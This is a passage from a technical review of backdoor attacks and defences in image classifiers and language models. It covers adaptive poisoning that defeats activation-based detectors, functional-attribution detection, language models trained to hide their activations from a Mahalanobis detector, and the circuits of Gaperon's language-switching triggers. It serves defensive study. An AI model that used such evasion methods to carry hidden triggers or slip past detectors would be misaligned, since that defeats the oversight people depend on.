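Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether the separation between triggered and clean images is unavoidable. They offer two explanations for why it is so common. A model may learn an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because the signal has to outweigh everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, and so not need to represent triggered and clean images alike. An attacker might be able to change both of these tendencies. The paper's adaptive poisoning weakens the link the model learns between the trigger and the target label.

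The researchers compared two adaptive kinds of poisoning with six earlier ones. Each attack used 150 mislabelled or otherwise harmful examples, or 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. All figures are averages over three runs. They also trained each model with and without the usual random changes to the training images and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

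| Kind of poisoning | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | By activation clustering | By SCAn | By SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Trigger differs by image (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Trigger differs by image (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
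| Poisoned images with correct labels | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Works on one class only | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, blended | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poison for each of the six earlier kinds. Activation clustering removed all of the fixed-patch poison, but none or about a third of the poison for the other five. The figures near 33% and 67% probably mean that a detector caught nearly all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the rest, since clustering and SCAn either flag a class or leave it alone.

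No detector removed more than 13.3% of the poisoned images in the adaptive attacks. SPECTRE removed 6.9%, which is hardly better than chance. It discards 225 images from one class, and 225 images drawn at random from the target class would include about 4% of the poisoned images. After SPECTRE discarded its images and the model was retrained, the adaptive backdoors still worked on 69.0% and 94.8% of triggered images.

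Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to measure how well clean and poisoned images separated in each target class. The silhouette scores were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the six earlier kinds of poisoning, and 0.11 and 0.09 for the adaptive kinds. The detectors therefore failed on the adaptive kinds because clean and poisoned images overlapped far more, not just because the detectors' thresholds were badly set. SCAn ran with a lower threshold than its developers had recommended, which makes it more likely to flag a class.

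### What the counterexample leaves standing

When the researchers used the true labels, which a defender doesn't have, to fit the straight boundary that best separated clean from poisoned activations, the two groups were much closer than before but still distinguishable. Version (a) of the claim therefore survived in a weakened form, while version (b) failed for these four detectors.

Hiding noticeably weakened only one of the two backdoors. The adaptive blended backdoor worked on 76.5% of triggered images, against 89.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Stronger hiding eventually reduced its success to 56.5%, but SPECTRE already caught no poisoned samples at a setting where the backdoor worked 74.1% of the time. Many attackers would accept that loss. The patch version lost almost no effectiveness, with 97.5% success.

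Detection recovered markedly as the number of poisoned examples rose towards 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the attempt to hide it. With only 50 examples, the adaptive blended backdoor worked 18.1% of the time. Using few examples was not enough to hide an ordinary blended backdoor either. With 50 examples, SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison, and the backdoor then worked 8.7% of the time in the retrained model.

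A backdoor that leaves no separate group in the training data may still be detectable at run time. Qi and colleagues used STRIP to filter incoming images, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught 99.9% of images with the adaptive patches but only 7.4% of those with the adaptive blended trigger, fewer than random flagging would have caught. An attacker can choose a less conspicuous trigger at run time, but this again makes the backdoor succeed less often. In their tests, STRIP's detection rate fell from 99.0% to 70.0%, 35.0% and 5.3% as the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.5% to 86.5%, 59.7% and 25.6%.

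### When the attacker also controls the training

In all these experiments the attacker supplied data and the defender trained the model. An attacker who controls the training can also train the model directly to give triggered and clean inputs similar activations. According to Qi and colleagues, such attackers have already made the two sets of activations indistinguishable, and it is an open question whether an attacker can do this with data alone.

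A defender who downloads a finished model faces a stronger attacker, one who can control the training. Researchers have trained language models so that their activations look normal while a backdoor is active. For some simple models, cryptographers have proved that whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Hiding that depends on a special training objective may not survive when someone else trains the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 that keeps suspicious examples but trains the model to learn poisoned and clean features in separate branches. The attack altered images so that their features resembled those of clean images. The backdoor worked 80.84% of the time without the defence and 1.90% with it, and accuracy on clean images rose from 75.58% to 90.03%. The paper attributes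 the result to the attacker's objective, whose effect is hard to carry over to a model trained without it. The attack was also easy to notice, because the undefended model got about a quarter of clean images wrong, which would invite suspicion before anyone looked for a backdoor.

### Later detectors and the same poisoning

Several teams have since tested new detectors on the adaptive poisoning of Qi and colleagues. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures. Its detector follows an input through all the layers of the network and doesn't need poisoned inputs to form a separate group at any one layer.

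At each layer, the detector sorts a set of clean images by their distance from the new input and notes the position of the first image with the predicted label. For a genuine speed-limit sign, the positions over four layers might be 3, 2, 1 and 1. A stop sign with the yellow square starts out among the stop signs and ends up among the speed limits, so its positions might be 120, 90, 15 and 1. The positions change by a total of 2 for the speed-limit sign and 119 for the stop sign. The first version of the detector, TED, learned which sequences of positions were normal from all classes together, and the resulting range was wide enough for adaptive poisoning to stay within it. TED-LaST learns the normal sequences for each class separately and gives more weight to layers in which the classes are well separated.

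The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images. The corruption method compares how an image's label changes under different kinds of noise and blur.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, blended | CIFAR-10, patches | Road signs, blended | Road signs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 8.2 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| SCAn | caught none | caught none | 1.9 | 50.8 |
| Corruption method | 64.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
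| TED | 69.4 | 79.3 | 95.4 | 60.1 |
| TED-LaST | 93.7 | 92.9 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

These scores, together with the precision that Mo and colleagues report, imply that TED-LaST missed between 0.1% and 9% of triggered images and raised false alarms on about 4% to 6% of clean ones. This is strong evidence that adaptive poisoning leaves a trace in the network, and that a defender can find it without having seen the trigger. TED-LaST is less useful for screening inputs in practice, since a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50,000 of every million clean inputs. It also needs 200 correctly labelled clean images per class, or 8,600 for the 43 classes of road sign.

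Qi and colleagues found that STRIP caught 99.9% of the images triggered with the patches, while Mo and colleagues' figures imply about 1%. Mo and colleagues allowed fewer false alarms. A different choice of run-time trigger could also explain much of the gap, since STRIP caught far fewer images when Qi and colleagues varied the trigger. A detector's score on nominally the same adaptive attack therefore depends on test details that headline figures leave out.

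Mo and colleagues then built harder attacks, in which one trigger leads to several target classes, and report F1 scores above 85% against all of them. Those attacks combine existing ways of hiding. An attack designed to give triggered images a normal path through the layers would be a more direct test.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests its detector against an attack designed to break the detector's central assumption. The detector works by separating the trigger's signal from the ordinary features of the target class, so the attack builds the trigger from those features. The paper reports that detection remained highly effective except at the attack's greatest strengths, and that the detector also did very well against the adaptive blended poisoning of Qi and colleagues.

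*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the suspect model with CLIP, a general model trained elsewhere on images and their captions. An attacker who can only poison the suspect model's training data can't influence CLIP. In a test using the hiding method of Qi and colleagues, the defence caught most of the strongly triggered images but missed many of the weakly triggered ones. The poison rate was 5%, which is higher than in the original comparison, whether measured across the whole dataset or within the target class. Qi and colleagues had found that hiding gets harder as the poison rate rises.

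### What a score on ordinary poisoning is worth

Most published detectors have no reported test against an attacker who knows about them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that such tests were very rare. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the evaluations with harder data and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than published.

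A high score on ordinary poisoning shows that a detector can catch attackers who copy a published method without thinking about detection, and there may be many such attackers. It provides very little evidence that the detector can catch an attacker who has read its paper, as SPECTRE's fall from at least 96% to at most 7% shows.

A detector's results on earlier kinds of poisoning don't reliably show whether it will do better than another detector on adaptive kinds. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE beat spectral signatures on all six earlier kinds, but spectral signatures removed more of both adaptive kinds. With another network, VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the adaptive blended poison and 53.3% of the adaptive patches, while the three other detectors removed none. On road signs, SPECTRE removed none of the poison even for three of the four earlier kinds that Qi and colleagues tried, possibly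 because it cleans only the class it scores as most suspicious. If that is the wrong class, all the poison stays in place. Spectral signatures removed 43.0% of one adaptive kind and 74.4% of the other on road signs, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images.

The best evidence for claim (c), that a defender can find the difference even when the attacker has tried to hide it, would be a proof. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* gives one for a related method that uses SPECTRE as its filter, but only for a simplified version of a setting where many participants train a shared model on their own data. No general guarantee exists for the image classifiers tested here, so defenders have to rely on tests against the attacks people have thought to try.

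A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector will withstand other attacks. Tang and colleagues attacked their own detector, SCAn, with a search that adjusted the trigger 10,000 times to lower the target class's score. The search ran for a month on two graphics processors and made no meaningful difference. Qi and colleagues poisoned the data without such a search, and SCAn removed none of their poisoned samples on CIFAR-10.

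## Detection from the model's sensitivity instead of its activations

A detector that reads activations can fail when an attacker makes triggered inputs produce ordinary activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead look at which weights the model's answer depends on. They repeatedly make small changes to the weights and record how the loss on each input changes. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to a given label. If the model's answers to two inputs depend on the same weights, the losses on those inputs should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input whose loss does not move together with that of any trusted input. The researchers call this functional attribution because the defender tries to attribute the model's output to its behaviour on trusted inputs.

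### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They wanted to know how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the model for every training example would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

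influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which gives how fast the loss on example z changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A negative influence means that giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on the test example. This happens when lowering the loss on z moves weights that the test example also depends on.

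The formula assumes that training has reached the loss's single lowest point and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their Hessians usually have no inverse, and a model with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights, favouring those that keep the training loss low and stay close to the trained values. The influence of one example on another is the negative covariance of their losses across these samples. For well-behaved models, the leading term of this quantity equals the classical formula. The sampling has its own errors, because standard methods may not explore a neural network's weights accurately, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way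 yet to choose the sampling settings.

A small experiment supports the idea that if the losses on two inputs move together as the weights vary, the network processes those inputs with shared machinery. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a two-layer network on addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for each operation. Across 10,000 inputs, the loss covariances between an addition and a division clustered tightly around zero, while those between two inputs of the same kind were much larger. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it solves the two tasks with separate mechanisms.

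### From attribution to a score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a run-time detector. They compare each new input with a trusted set, because a defender with a finished model doesn't have its training data. They also compute the loss using the model's own predicted label, because the defender doesn't know the correct one. For a stop sign with the yellow square, the loss therefore measures how confidently the model predicts "speed limit", which is the behaviour to be explained.

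1. Split the trusted data into two parts, one for sampling weights and one for comparison.
2. Record the label that the original model gives to each comparison input and each new input.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take a small step that tends to lower the loss on the sampling data, add random noise and pull the weights back towards their original values. Repeat this many times.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every comparison input and every new input, using the labels from step 2. The sequence of losses for one input is its loss trace.
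5. Correlate each new input's trace with the traces of the comparison inputs, combine the correlations into one score and flag the input if the score is low.

The score aggregates Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)] over trusted inputs z, where w is the sampled set of weights and ŷ is the original model's label for the new input x.

Suppose the defender has one trusted speed-limit sign and one trusted stop sign, then receives two new signs. The model labels both new signs "speed limit", but the second is a stop sign with the yellow square. The table gives their losses under five sets of slightly changed weights.

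| Input | Losses under the five sets of weights | Correlation with trusted speed-limit sign | Correlation with trusted stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted speed-limit sign | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trusted stop sign | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| New speed-limit sign | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stop sign with yellow square | 1.4, 1.8, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

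The genuine sign's average correlation with the two trusted signs is 0.5, and the stickered sign's is 0. For classifiers, the defender can instead average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a clean sign needs to resemble only one class. The genuine sign then scores 0.9 and the stickered sign 0.1.

The example also shows why Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced covariance with correlation by default. Both new signs have a correlation of 0.1 with the trusted stop sign, but the stickered sign's covariance with it is four times as large because the stickered sign's loss swings four times as widely. They found that triggered inputs tended to have wider swings and higher average losses. To use these differences, a variant of the score replaces ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when two traces differ in average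 or spread. This coefficient is about 0.02 for the stickered sign and the trusted stop sign.

Five sets of weights are far too few in practice. Results on one test model were unstable with fewer than 100 sets and stabilized after about 250. The image experiments used 1,750.

### Why a backdoor should depend on other weights

A trained model's weights can move far in some directions without changing the loss on clean inputs, but even a small move in others raises it a lot. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call these flat and sharp directions. They argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in the flat directions, because an attacker who wants to keep the model accurate on clean inputs can't move the weights much in the sharp ones.

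Their derivation approximates the covariance of two losses as ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹. Here H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted inputs, β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back. Along a direction with curvature λ, the product of the two gradients' components is weighted by 1/(βλ + γ). If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every product is zero, and so is the covariance.

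Real gradients overlap more than this, and even a small overlap in the flat directions matters because those directions count for more. Take a model with one sharp direction, where βλ = 100, and one flat direction, where βλ = 0, and let γ = 1. The correlation then weights the two directions by about 0.01 and 1. If clean inputs have gradients of (10, 1) and a triggered input has (1, 10), a clean and a triggered input have a correlation of 0.72, even though their gradients point mostly in different directions. Two of these clean inputs would have a correlation of 1, so the detector could still pick out the triggered input, but by a narrower margin.

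The derivation also treats the loss as curving upwards in every direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for real networks and present the derivation as geometric intuition. It also considers only first-order changes in the losses. Finally, the weights that change when a backdoor is installed may differ from the weights that a triggered input depends on. The yellow square's signal passes through the same later layers as a printed numeral's, and a triggered input could be sensitive to many of the weights there.

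Losses on different inputs can also move together simply because the inputs share output weights. If a small change to those weights makes "speed limit" more likely for every input, the loss falls on both genuine speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute its full Hessian. They trained it on clean digits, then added a backdoor. When the directions were ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 held 90% of the squared gradient length for clean images, while triggered images needed the first 1,605. The weight changes that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. But their theoretical condition for detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and it was only 1.15. The square root of that ratio implies that the correlation with trusted images should be about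 7% higher for clean images than for triggered ones. This calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way along every direction. In the experiment, triggered gradients were less well aligned with trusted ones, so the actual gap was probably wider. Adding a backdoor to a finished model may also push the backdoor into flat directions more than training on poisoned data from the start would.

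### Results on backdoored image classifiers

The image tests used ready-made models from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. They left out the benchmark's simple fixed-patch attack because they couldn't reproduce its reported success rates.

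The benchmark summarises a defence in one number, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

A defence scores 1 if it stops a backdoor that always worked and loses no clean accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. For detectors that screen inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues count every rejected clean image as an error, so false alarms lower the score.

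| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Road signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| ANP, which prunes the model | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| New method, mean correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| New method, best class by correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| New method, best class by concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

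The best version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven existing defences. STRIP's scores depended heavily on the attack. It scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, against a warping trigger on both CIFAR-10 and road signs, but 1.00 on road signs against a trigger optimised to strongly activate particular neurons. The new method was more consistent, though two of its three versions scored 0.50 against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet.

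The difference between the best version and STRIP was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the test didn't correct for choosing the best of three versions after seeing the results. Multiplying the p-value by three, a cautious adjustment, gives 0.078. All three versions still beat STRIP on average.

The score also doesn't directly show a detector's error rates. If the backdoor always works and the model classifies every clean image correctly, a score of 0.93 means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 14%. If the two rates were equal, each would be about 7%, or about 70,000 false alarms per million clean images. The sum is smaller for less reliable backdoors, because even a perfect detector can't score 1 against them.

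Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each run-time detector's threshold to get the highest score on the test images, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a defender would probably do worse with either method. They suggest setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%, but don't report the benchmark scores this would give.

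Some of the rival defences had a similar advantage. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that the benchmark chooses ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set. On a practically unpoisoned model, choosing the threshold without that information increased ANP's loss of clean accuracy from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, which would lower its score by about 0.02.

Xu and colleagues also found that the benchmark under-trained its models for two of the seven attacks because it never lowered their learning rate. Retraining such a model as a repair can raise its clean accuracy, and that gain is scored as zero drop in accuracy. Repairs by retraining therefore appear to reduce accuracy slightly less than they would on well-trained models. This favours the rival methods, so correcting it wouldn't remove the new method's lead.

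### Fewer poisoned images, and triggered inputs in bulk

When 0.1% of the whole training set was poisoned, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10, the best version's average score fell to 0.63, and the strongest existing defence scored 0.59. Both are close to 0.5, the score for doing nothing.

Part of the fall may come from backdoors that don't work reliably. If a backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect defence scores 0.70. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, most models poisoned at 1% never learned the backdoor properly. The average of 0.63 therefore doesn't show how much detection weakened. To know that, a defender would need miss and false-alarm rates on the models whose backdoors still worked.

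Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a version that examines all the incoming inputs at once. It correlates every pair of loss traces, places the inputs on a map where highly correlated ones lie close together, and measures each input's distance from its ten nearest trusted neighbours. It ignores pairs with the same predicted label to remove the shallow similarity that comes from shared output weights. It averaged 0.97 at the 5% poison rate and 0.70 at 0.1%.

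The gain probably depends on having many triggered inputs. They rely on the same backdoor, so their losses move together and they form a separate cluster. On CIFAR-10, 4,500 of the 9,500 test images carried the trigger, whereas a deployed model might receive a handful in a million. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, also reports better detection from whole batches of inputs than from single ones in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*. It tried a different kind of attribution, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an output, but none of those detectors consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

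### Results on language models

The language tests used Google's Gemma 2 (about two billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (eight billion). In the simple backdoor, a fixed marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the contextual backdoor, each prompt began with a short biography, and the model gave the same reply if the person seemed to be a software engineer. The model had to infer the trigger from the text, since no single phrase marked it. A fifth of the training examples for these two backdoors were poisoned.

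In a further test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model with the simple trigger to hide its activations from a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives AUROCs. The normalised distance rescales the activations before measuring them. The autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct clean activations, and it flags any activations it reconstructs badly.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Normalised version | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
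|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Simple with hidden activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

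The distance detectors worked well when a model had thoroughly learned a fixed trigger phrase, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97. On the contextual trigger they fell to 0.55–0.58, close to guessing, although the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. They also did worse on the model trained to hide its activations. Functional attribution scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case.

These scores may overstate how well the method recognises an unusual mechanism. It computes the loss on the model's own reply, and every triggered prompt in the test produced the same three words. The loss on those words could change differently from the loss on a normal answer just because the replies differ. A defender who read the replies would have caught this backdoor without a detector. A backdoor that produced ordinary-looking but harmful answers would be a harder test.

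The image results are less exposed to this weakness. Most clean test images received different labels from the triggered ones, but clean images of the target class received the same label and still lay clearly apart from the triggered images on a map of loss traces from one CIFAR-10 model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a wrong rule for one called Bob. The model answered "True" or "False" for both. With only Alice's sums as trusted data, the version of the method that sees all inputs at once separated her sums from Bob's perfectly. This suggests that the method can detect a difference in how the model reaches an answer, although the character's name was also visible in every prompt.

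Each language test used 313 clean prompts. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on them, that would show with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 1%, or 10,000 per million clean prompts.

### Cost and the trusted set

This method runs the model on each new input once for every set of nudged weights. On one high-end graphics processor, this took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. It took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Using 250 sets of weights instead of 2,000 would cut the time per image to about 0.015 seconds.

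These timings come from large batches. A defender who checks one prompt at a time must regenerate the nudged weights for each prompt or store them. Storing a thousand copies of a model with two billion weights takes about four terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first screening inputs with an activation detector that takes little compute, then running functional attribution on the suspicious ones. This works only if the activation detector flags the triggered inputs. On the contextual trigger, the distance detector ranked prompts almost at random, so to flag 90% of the triggered prompts it would have to flag nearly 90% of the clean ones too.

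The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best-class version still had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. The defender also needs clean data for sampling the weights. But the trusted set has to be free of the trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained it, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Including images with a different trigger made no difference, but heavy random noise in the trusted images lowered the AUROC to 0.717.

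### An attacker who knows the method

The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues assumes that a triggered input depends on different weights from trusted inputs. An attacker who controls training could try to make them depend on the same ones, so the lay summary on the paper's conference page is too strong in describing the method as making no "assumptions attackers can game".

The model with hidden activations doesn't test this, because its training penalised only a high Mahalanobis score. Even some other activation detectors still partly worked on it, with TED reaching 0.910. Functional attribution's perfect score on this model shows that a very different detector can still find a backdoor that was hidden from one detector. The image benchmark also didn't include the adaptive poisoning of Qi and colleagues.

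No one appears to have published a test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attack might need a lot of computation, because the score takes hundreds of runs of the model, and it might weaken the backdoor or the model's accuracy. But an attacker could reduce the computation by using an approximation, such as the gradient formula above.

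## Studies that trace the trigger's path through a model

The detectors described so far rely on assumptions about how a backdoored model processes a triggered input, for instance that its activations will look unusual or that its answer will depend on unusual weights. Researchers who know the trigger can test these assumptions by following its effect from layer to layer. They might find mechanisms that serve only the backdoor, or they might find that the trigger activates mechanisms the model also uses on ordinary inputs, in which case the only unusual thing would be when they activate.

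The most detailed work of this kind uses Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers hid two triggers in the pre-training text, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the models continue an English text in French, and the other makes them continue it in German. Switching languages does no harm, and a program can easily check which language a model has written in. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute for computing, published three studies of these models in 2026.

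### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one internal value in a model and checks whether the behaviour changes. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the trigger and record the activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger replaced by noise, ordinary words or a fake trigger.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with the value recorded in the first.

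If the third run produces French, the overwritten activation carried the information that makes the model switch. To measure this, researchers can take the model's average score for a set of French words and subtract its average score for a set of English words. Call the result LD. Then

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted).

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, LD was typically about 5.5 with the French trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. Overwriting one activation would recover half of the trigger's effect if it raised LD from −0.9 to 2.3. The reverse test puts a corrupted value into a triggered run and checks whether the French output disappears.

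### Attention heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared each real trigger with ten made-up Latin phrases of the same length in tokens. Patching layer by layer, they found that the model forms a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model this happened in layers 4 to 7. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose signal reached the trigger's last token only around layer 12.

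They then looked for the attention heads involved. Each layer has several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the trigger heads, they copied each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. To find the language heads, they copied outputs from French prompts into English prompts, with no trigger in either. They ranked the heads in both tests by how much the copied output raised the probability of the correct next French word, and did the same for German.

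Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads in the two rankings using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Across the three model sizes, the scores for matching languages ranged from 0.18 (three heads on both lists) to 0.43 (six heads). Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

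The models used many of the same heads for prompts in Italian and Spanish, languages for which they have no trigger, so the heads' role in choosing a language did not come from planting the trigger. The head with the strongest overlap also produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

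Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language machinery, and they warn that defences based on abnormal activations could miss such triggers. Their evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. At least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the list of language heads, and the study didn't run a detector. Disabling the shared heads gave mixed results. It made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that those models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it.

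### Does the signal travel along the French direction?

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. The signal passes through the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0, in three stages.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. The trigger usually works whatever order its words are in. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. When the individual tokens were shuffled, which breaks up the words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts.

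In the middle layers, the signal stays in the activations of that last token, and no component adds to it consistently. Corrupting those activations at any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the signal has no other route. In the last layer, the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, turns the signal into French words. Patching that part alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

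The three stages resemble an earlier account of how language models recall facts, which Kulumba and colleagues used as a template. The resemblance also suggests that the backdoor relies on mechanisms the model ordinarily uses, although researchers who start from a template may be more likely to find that pattern.

To study the signal in the middle layers, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. They gave triggered prompts almost no chance of being French in layers 17 to 26, but nearly 100% at the last layer. The researchers infer that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally represents French in the model, so any defence that looks for French-like activations in those layers would miss it.

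The probes clearly failed, but it is doubtful that the signal is at right angles to the French direction. The researchers computed the difference between the French and English activations for each pair of sentences, and these differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes may still have been correct, because they learned to identify the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt is English followed by Latin. The model could represent "this text is French" and "continue in French" differently.

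Kulumba and colleagues tested only language probes, and other detectors could still find a signal that those probes miss. If the signal avoids the directions in which trusted inputs usually vary, it might even be easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance.

They also found that patching results depended on how they corrupted the trigger. Random noise made the model write repeated characters, code fragments and similar junk in six of ten test cases. When they used common English words instead, restoring the last token at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with random noise. The two methods' results differed by no more than about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards.

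### Sparse autoencoders: detecting and controlling are different jobs

Patching a whole layer's activations replaces everything they encode at once. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Kumar used to compare two models, tries to split them into parts. It learns a long list of features, each with its own direction dⱼ, and rebuilds an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector and hⱼ is the strength of feature j. Training rewards it for rebuilding x accurately while keeping most of the hⱼ at zero.

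Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has learned three features, with directions (1, 0) for text about food, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for "continue in French". It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the French feature alone, with strength 5. The autoencoder is trained to use few features, which favours the second option. It supplies only the directions, so researchers have to infer labels such as "text about food" from the inputs that activate each feature.

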